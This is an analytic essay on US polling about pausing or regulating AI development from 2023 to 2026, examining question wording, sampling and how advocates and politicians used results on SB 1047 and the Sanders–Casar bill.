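The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that tries to raise awareness of threats to humanity's survival, tested how information about AI risk affects opinions. In April 2023 it surveyed 300 US residents, in groups of 50, through Prolific, a paid survey site that Rethink Priorities also used. Participants said whether AI laboratories should pause training of systems more advanced than GPT-4 for at least six months, and whether the government should impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not pause quickly. They then read or watched a media item about AI risk, such as a CNN interview with the AI researcher Stuart Russell or a Time article calling for a complete shutdown, and answered again.

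| Question | Answer | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should laboratories pause? | Yes | 24% | 39% |
| | Maybe | 37% | 34% |
| | No | 39% | 27% |
| Should the government impose a moratorium if they don't? | Yes | 22% | 35% |
| | Maybe | 34% | 34% |
| | No | 44% | 31% |

The first column of results, from before participants saw any media, may matter more than the change. The study asked about the open letter's own proposal, and only 24% said yes, while more said "maybe" and even more said no. Rethink Priorities, using the same website in the same month, had found twice as much support for a pause that it described less precisely. Some of the gap must come from the "maybe" option, which people with a mild preference could choose instead of yes or no. The samples also differed, since the Observatory's account describes no weighting, and a reader of the study pointed out that Prolific's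 users are unusually liberal and educated. Still, the study is a reason to doubt that a majority firmly supported the letter's proposal in April 2023.

A rise of 15 points in "yes" answers among 300 people is about four standard errors even on a cautious calculation, so chance does not explain it. The cause is less clear. The Observatory's account does not mention a control group, in which people would have read about something else before answering again. Participants who had just watched a warning about AI could easily have guessed what the researchers hoped to hear. They also answered straight away, so nobody knows whether the effect lasted a week. And unlike people following a public debate, they saw warnings without an equally strong case against a pause.

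The comparison between media items is weaker still. After the CNN and CNBC items, 54% said laboratories should pause, while "yes" answers fell in a group given a Fox News item. With 50 people in a group, the margin of error on that 54% is about 14 points either way, so much of the difference could be noise. The study can show that many people's answers changed within minutes, but not where public opinion would settle once people had heard both sides.

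In July and August 2025 the Program for Public Consultation at the University of Maryland surveyed 1,202 adults. Respondents were receptive to the argument that regulation may harm innovation, but majorities in both parties still favoured five proposals in Congress to regulate AI. In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute asked voters about federal oversight of advanced AI in eight ways, five of which had them choose between oversight and a lighter approach. Support for oversight ranged from 59% to 78%, and opposition never exceeded 24%.

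Support for a pause was much less steady in the same survey, shifting by 42 points depending on which alternative was offered. Support varied by only 19 points across the eight oversight questions, even though they differed in policy as well as wording. Voters seem fairly sure they want the government to oversee AI but quite unsure whether it should stop development. No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested how arguments for and against a pause affect support for one.

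### Who answers the polls

If people who join opt-in panels were unusually nervous about AI, the majorities might come from the sampling method. Comparing their answers with those of random samples would test this. The main pause polls of 2023 all used opt-in panels, so nobody can make this comparison properly for a pause. The comparison is possible for questions about the pace of AI, which pollsters using both methods asked in 2026.

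In the random-sample polls, 63% (Pew Research Center) and 64% (AP-NORC) of respondents said "too fast". The opt-in polls fall on either side, at 57% (Blue Rose Research) and 71% (the Economist/YouGov poll that Tech Newsday reported), so there is no sign here that opt-in panels exaggerate caution overall. But the two opt-in results differ by 14 points, so it is risky to rely on any single opt-in poll.

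The polls are less consistent on age. In the AI Policy Institute's opt-in survey of June 2026, 41% of voters aged 18 to 34 were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 73% of those aged 65 and over. But Ortutay and Sanders report that in AP-NORC's survey three months later, people under 30 were more concerned than people aged 60 or older. In the Fox News poll, which drew voters at random from a national voter file, voters under 30 were also more likely than those over 65 to prefer a careful approach.

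Opt-in panels alone don't explain this. In YouGov's August 2025 opt-in poll, 42% of adults under 30 said AI's drawbacks outweighed its benefits, versus 30% of those 65 and over. The AI Policy Institute's supplier may have reached unusually enthusiastic young people, or its question may have made older people think of different risks. Either way, national totals look more reliable than claims about which age group is most worried.

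### Do repeated majorities settle the matter?

People who take the polls seriously can reply that polls keep finding majorities for caution, regardless of the pollster, the question wording or the respondents' party. If respondents were guessing, the results should sometimes go the other way.

This reply holds for general caution about AI, which appears in random samples as well as opt-in panels and persists after people hear a counter-argument. Just over half of Republicans still told AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast, despite President Trump's opposition to slowing it. His opposition is a harder test than most message experiments, though party loyalty may not have had its full effect yet. In the same poll, about 4 in 10 adults trusted neither party on AI, and only about half of Democrats and Republicans thought their own party was better on the issue.

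The reply is much weaker for a pause. Pseudo-opinions can produce the same majority repeatedly if every question nudges people the same way, and the word "pause" suggests something sensible and temporary each time. When pollsters have offered a "maybe" or a credible alternative, support for stopping development has dropped below a quarter. Most people probably do want AI to be handled carefully, and work out an answer about a pause from that when asked.

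A pollster could test how firm these opinions are by asking the same people the same pause question a few months apart. Adding this question to both rounds of Annenberg's 2026 interviews would have shown how many people changed their minds.

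## How have advocates and opponents used the results?

If many people form a view on a pause only when a pollster asks, their answers may depend heavily on who writes the question. Several of the questions about slowing AI came from organisations campaigning on the issue, which also chose which results to include in their press releases.

### The AI Policy Institute

Daniel Colson set up the AI Policy Institute in 2023 both to poll the public and to argue for regulation. It released its first results in its launch announcement, *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI as New Institute Launches*. In the announcement, the institute complained that AI policy lacked an organisation to "both gauge and shape public opinion", and promised to "pressure lawmakers to take action". It said polling would make lawmakers treat it as an expert on AI and the results would show them that slowing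 AI down was popular, but admitted that voters cared less about AI than about other issues.

The institute described its core mission as demonstrating "that the general public has valid concerns about the future of AI", so it knew what it hoped to find before it polled anyone. That doesn't make its numbers wrong, and YouGov carried out the first survey for it, but readers have good reason to check its claims against the survey questions.

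The institute's best-known claim was that 72% of voters preferred slowing AI down and "just 8%" preferred speeding it up. If AI Impacts' list is right, the 8% came from a different question, and pairing the two figures raised the ratio from six to one to nine to one. The error was probably unintentional, and six to one is still a large majority. The institute also gave two figures for the share of voters who thought AI could accidentally cause a catastrophe, 83% under the headline and 86% in the list of findings. It did not mention in the release that the question about pace had no option for keeping the current pace.

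Journalists worked from the release. DailyAI's *The public would prefer slower AI development, poll reveals* (2023) repeated the 86% figure but described it as the share who "foresee" potential catastrophes, which sounds more like a prediction than what voters had agreed to. It also quoted Jack Clark, whom it wrongly called the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. Clark, a co-founder, thought the results appeared to show "a divergence between elite opinion and popular opinion".

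The institute had surveyed only voters, so its poll could not measure elite opinion. Elites were divided, since more than a thousand people, many of them technology leaders, had signed the open letter in March. In the poll, 70% of voters agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in a statement they signed in May. Clark's remark better fits the question of how fast to develop AI, because those companies kept building more powerful models.

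The AI Policy Institute later gave TIME exclusive access to the 2024 poll in which 75% of both Democrats and Republicans preferred a "careful controlled approach". TIME presented the result as a rejection of the technology industry's argument that regulation would help China. By 2026 lobbyists were quoting the institute's surveys. In the institute's *Battleground Voters Want AI Guardrails*, which covered contested seats in Congress, Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, referred to "our polling" and concluded "that's why we need AI legislation now".

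### What gets lost in the publicity

In April 2023, some people who shared YouGov's 69% result kept the phrase "some kinds of AI development" and warned that the question was one-sided. Such qualifications are easy to omit. Rethink Priorities' *New surveys find that most Americans support AI regulation* (2023) introduced its own result as support for "a pause on AI research", and specified only in the next sentence that the 51% had backed a temporary pause on "some types of AI development".

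In other ways Rethink Priorities was more careful than the AI Policy Institute. The headline of its press release was about support for regulation, but the release also included findings that suggested little alarm about AI, such as how few people worried about it day to day. It also included a study of why some people rejected the statement on extinction risk. Of those who did, 36% thought other problems mattered more and 23% did not believe AI would cause extinction. The AI Policy Institute's launch release listed no findings that might weaken the case for slowing down.

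The two organisations also got different results on the extinction statement. Rethink Priorities estimated that 59% of adults agreed with it and 26% disagreed, while 70% of voters agreed in the institute's poll. The polls covered different populations and may have offered different answer options, so neither figure is clearly better, but someone campaigning for a slowdown would naturally quote the 70%.

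Politicians shorten results as well. In the Wall Street Journal article *AI Is a Threat to Everything the American People Hold Dear*, Senator Bernie Sanders wrote that 55% of Americans "think AI will do more harm than good". Quinnipiac had asked about harm and good in people's day-to-day lives, and someone who expects AI to make daily life worse may still expect it to help medicine or science. The polls Sanders cited in the article covered jobs, regulation and data centres, and none of the figures was about a pause.

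Campaigners have also used general poll results against individual opponents. Demand Progress' *Instead of Listening to Americans* cited several polls against Senator Ted Cruz, including one of the group's own, in which 57% wanted more government oversight of AI companies even if it meant slower progress. That result is evidence against a senator who wants almost no oversight, but it reveals little about how much slower people would want AI to become.

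### The polls on California's SB 1047

In 2024, supporters and opponents of State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 commissioned or promoted polls about it. Because the polls concerned the same bill, their methods are easier to compare. The bill covered AI models whose training runs used more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million. Developers could go above the threshold if they took precautions against catastrophic harm, so the bill did not cap compute, but it did use compute to decide which models to regulate.

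The AI Policy Institute's *SB 1047 Survey* (2024) described a law that would require companies to "conduct safety tests" and make them liable if their models caused catastrophic harm and they had not taken appropriate precautions. Respondents then read supporters' concerns about cyberattacks and biological weapons, and opponents' concerns that companies would leave the state and that the law would fall hardest on small developers and open-source developers. Of the respondents, 59% supported the law and 20% opposed it. The Future of Life Institute publicised the result the same month as "broad and overwhelming support" in *Poll Shows Broad Popularity of CA SB1047 to Regulate AI* (2024).

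The poll question did give the opponents' case. Its description of the bill was a more serious problem, because few people would object to making a careless company pay for a catastrophe. The difficult issues were what counts as careless and who decides.

In August, by contrast, Rosenblatt (2024) reported for the polling firm Bold Decision that 28% of likely voters supported SB 1047 and 46% opposed it, in a memo titled *California Statewide Survey regarding AI*. The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, promoted the result shortly before the legislature's final votes. *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*, by the technology industry group Chamber of Progress, lists the California Chamber among the bill's critics. Rosenblatt addressed the memo to "Interested Parties" and did not name a client.

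Respondents to this poll first read that AI could bring California $400 billion in investment and up to 11 million jobs within five years. They then read that SB 1047 would create a new state agency and could make "small startup companies" pay tens of millions of dollars in fines if they didn't carry out "orders from state bureaucrats", and that "some say" such laws would drive away investment and jobs. They read no argument for the bill and nothing about safety tests or catastrophes. Few small startups could have afforded a training run large enough to fall under the bill.

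Rosenblatt wrote in his summary that voters had expressed "great concern" that laws such as SB 1047 would harm innovation, jobs and the economy. The pollster had raised that concern in the preamble, but none of the five questions in the memo covered it.

After criticism of its earlier polls, the AI Policy Institute wrote a new one with Dean Ball, a research fellow at George Mason University's Mercatus Center who opposed the bill. The institute's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* gives the full question, which covered safety protocols, audits, a new state board and lawsuits by the attorney general. The question included opponents' argument that the bill could concentrate power in the AI industry by harming open-source AI, and again included supporters' warnings about cyberattacks and biological weapons. Support was 62%, slightly higher than in July.

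| Poll (2024) | What respondents read | Support | Oppose | Neutral or unsure | Support among those who took a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute, July | Safety tests and liability for catastrophes, with arguments on both sides | 59% | 20% | 22% | 75% |
| Rosenblatt, 9–12 August | A new agency, fines for startups and lost jobs, with no argument in favour | 28% | 46% | 26% | 38% |
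| AI Policy Institute and Ball, 13–14 September | Safety protocols, audits, a state board and lawsuits, with arguments on both sides | 62% | 25% | 13% | 71% |

Support for the bill was 31 points lower in August than in July. Opinion is very unlikely to have fallen that far in August and recovered by mid-September, so nearly all of the gap must come from differences between the surveys. The warning that companies would leave California can't explain the gap alone, because the institute's July question included the same warning. The August question probably lowered support mostly by leaving out the case for the bill and describing it unflatteringly.

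The joint poll is the best of the three, and it gives some support to the institute's earlier findings. Support held up when an opponent helped write the question, which suggests that the institute's majority did not come from favourable wording alone. But the poll's two further questions about the bill, which got less attention, showed smaller leads for supporters. After longer arguments, 54% agreed more with supporters and 28% with opponents. When respondents saw who was on each side, 48% sided with supporters and 33% with opponents, so the lead had shrunk from 37 points to 15.

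Most of the change between the arguments and the endorsements, the last step, came from Democrats. The share of Democrats siding with the bill's supporters fell from 61% to 50%, while the Republican share went from 46% to 47%. The list of critics began with Nancy Pelosi and San Francisco's mayor, London Breed, both Democrats, and the list of supporters included Elon Musk. Many Democrats seem to have favored the bill until they learned which Democrats opposed it. The questions differed between the two steps, so the figures do not measure exactly how many people changed their minds.

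The two sides' polls also differed on whether California should regulate AI at all. In Rosenblatt's poll, 51% said AI policy was best handled at the federal level and 25% said the state level. In the joint poll, 47% wanted California to take the lead if Congress did not act, while 34% wanted to leave regulation to the federal government. Both results can be right, since many people would prefer a federal law but accept a state law if Congress did nothing.

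Supporters published more polls as the decision on SB 1047 approached. In AI Policy Institute's *Californians Support Strong Version of SB1047, Disagree With Anthropic’s Proposed Changes*, 65% of respondents supported the bill as it then stood. Few voters could have had an opinion on Anthropic's amendments before the survey described them. Economic Security Project Action, a co-sponsor of the bill, paid YouGov to ask voters nationwide whether California's governor should sign it, and published the results as *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024).

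The legislature passed SB 1047, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He then set up a working group on the most advanced AI models, according to the California Senate. One of its leaders, the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, had argued against SB 1047 (Carnegie Endowment, 2024). Wiener then introduced a milder bill, SB 53, which would write companies' existing voluntary safety practices into law. Newsom signed it in late September 2025 as the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which the Carnegie Endowment (2025) cites as an example of California's influence on AI policy.

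### The Sanders–Casar bill

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar of Texas announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026. It would ban superintelligent AI permanently and pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator had set safety rules, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders's Senate office. Six days later, Data for Progress, a progressive polling organisation, released a survey of more than 1,300 likely voters in which 68% supported the proposal and 25% opposed it. Support was 72% among Democrats, 70% among independents and 63% among Republicans.

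Those figures come from *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026), a report by the progressive news site Common Dreams that doesn't give the wording of the question or say who paid for the survey. Without the wording, readers can't tell whether respondents saw any arguments against the bill or knew that Sanders was behind it, which might have put off many Republicans. The report opens with the claim that voters want to pause "artificial intelligence development" and only later specifies that the proposal covered "advanced" AI.

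As Common Dreams describes it, the survey combined a temporary pause and a permanent ban in one proposal, so someone who wanted to ban superintelligence but let other AI development continue would have had to accept or reject both. Republican support also looks high compared with the 54% of Republicans who told AP-NORC later that month that AI was developing too quickly. Some supporters may think the present pace is fine and still want to rule out superintelligence, but others may have agreed just because the proposal sounded prudent.

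Respondents could not have judged the final text either, because Sanders and Casar had announced the bill but did not introduce it until two weeks after the poll, as ABC News reported in *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026). Schlangen (2026) argues in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*, an article for the libertarian magazine Reason, that the bill would outlaw AI that already exists. The bill forbids anyone to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of six listed characteristics that "could lead to" superintelligence. One is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, and Schlangen points out that the sponsors themselves had said current models can automate research.

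If Schlangen is right, voters who pictured a ban on some future machine were answering a different question from the one before Congress. The 68% figure is reasonable evidence that the summary was popular, but it doesn't show how people would feel about losing AI systems they already use.

The sponsors relied on more than polls. In the days around the survey's release, Sanders mainly cited warnings from people inside AI companies, while Casar spoke of public anger, saying in an interview covered by Common Dreams, "Everyday folks right now, they're pissed." Opponents mostly argued about consequences. ITIF (2026), a think tank for science and technology policy, called a ban "a profound mistake" that would deprive the country of medical breakthroughs and lower prices, and emphasized politicians' current focus on affordability.

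Congress has not passed the bill. In November Casar told an interviewer that a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that designs and builds better AI, should be a priority for the new Congress and might attract Republican votes.

### Do the majorities give lawmakers a mandate?

The AI Policy Institute has made the democratic argument most directly. It wrote at its launch that if politicians want to represent Americans effectively, "they must act aggressively to regulate AI's next phases of development". The argument's premise is that lawmakers should follow a large and lasting majority unless they have a good reason not to. Polls show such a majority, and it includes both parties. Most voters also distrust technology executives to regulate AI, so leaving the companies in charge goes against public opinion too. Without polls, lawmakers would hear mainly from people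 with the money and time to lobby them.

Critics can answer that sponsors choose the questions, and wording did matter in the SB 1047 polls, where a hostile version cut support by half. The Future of Life Institute seems to accept part of this point, since it encouraged "more such studies by independent researchers" when it reported its own 2025 survey. But the objection casts more doubt on particular numbers than on the general finding, because Pew and AP-NORC had no bill to promote and also found majorities who thought AI was moving too fast.

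Voters in the AI Policy Institute's June 2026 survey preferred mandatory standards to a pause by three to one, which weakens any claim of a public mandate for a pause. The finding deserves some extra weight because the institute was founded partly to promote slowing AI, although it also campaigns for mandatory standards. Supporters of the Sanders–Casar bill can cite 68% support, but that figure holds only when voters are not offered mandatory standards as an alternative.

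Even a clear majority may not decide how politicians vote. BeInCrypto's *97% of Americans Want AI Regulated* reported that in 2026 Sanders cited polling that 97% of Americans wanted rules on AI safety, while some Democrats dismissed the data centre moratorium he had proposed with Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez as "China First" and "idiocy". In August Axios asked possible Democratic presidential candidates about Sanders's call to pause AI itself. Its article *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (2026) reported that Ocasio-Cortez's chief of staff pointed to the moratorium bill and declined to comment on halting the technology. Representative Ro Khanna backed a pause on building data centres in three states.

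Data centres are a local issue with visible opponents, whereas few voters choose a candidate because of their position on training runs. Politicians may also think a bill is badly drafted or harmful, and a poll that summarises it in two sentences gives them little reason to change their minds. A governor who vetoes a bill that 62% of voters support takes only a small political risk if most of those voters first heard of it from the pollster and will have forgotten it by election day.
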